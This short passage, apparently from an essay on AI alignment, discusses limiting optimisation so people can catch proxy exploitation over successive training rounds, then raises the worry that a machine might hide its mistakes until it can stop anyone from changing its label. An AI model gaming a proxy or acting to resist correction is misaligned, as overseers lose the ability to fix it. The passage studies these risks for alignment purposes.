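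Limits on optimisation can give people time to detect and correct a proxy. If a penalty keeps the machine close to its previous behaviour, each round of training introduces only a few new kinds of output, which people can label before the next round. Engineers can then relax the limit gradually by starting each round from the last corrected policy. The results of Gao and colleagues suggest that several such rounds can go further than a single long one, at least while people's judgements remain reliable.

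But the approach assumes that the machine's early mistakes resemble its later ones. Makers can correct a machine that makes small, visible errors from the beginning, but Yudkowsky's machine makes none until it is also strong enough to stop anyone from changing the label.
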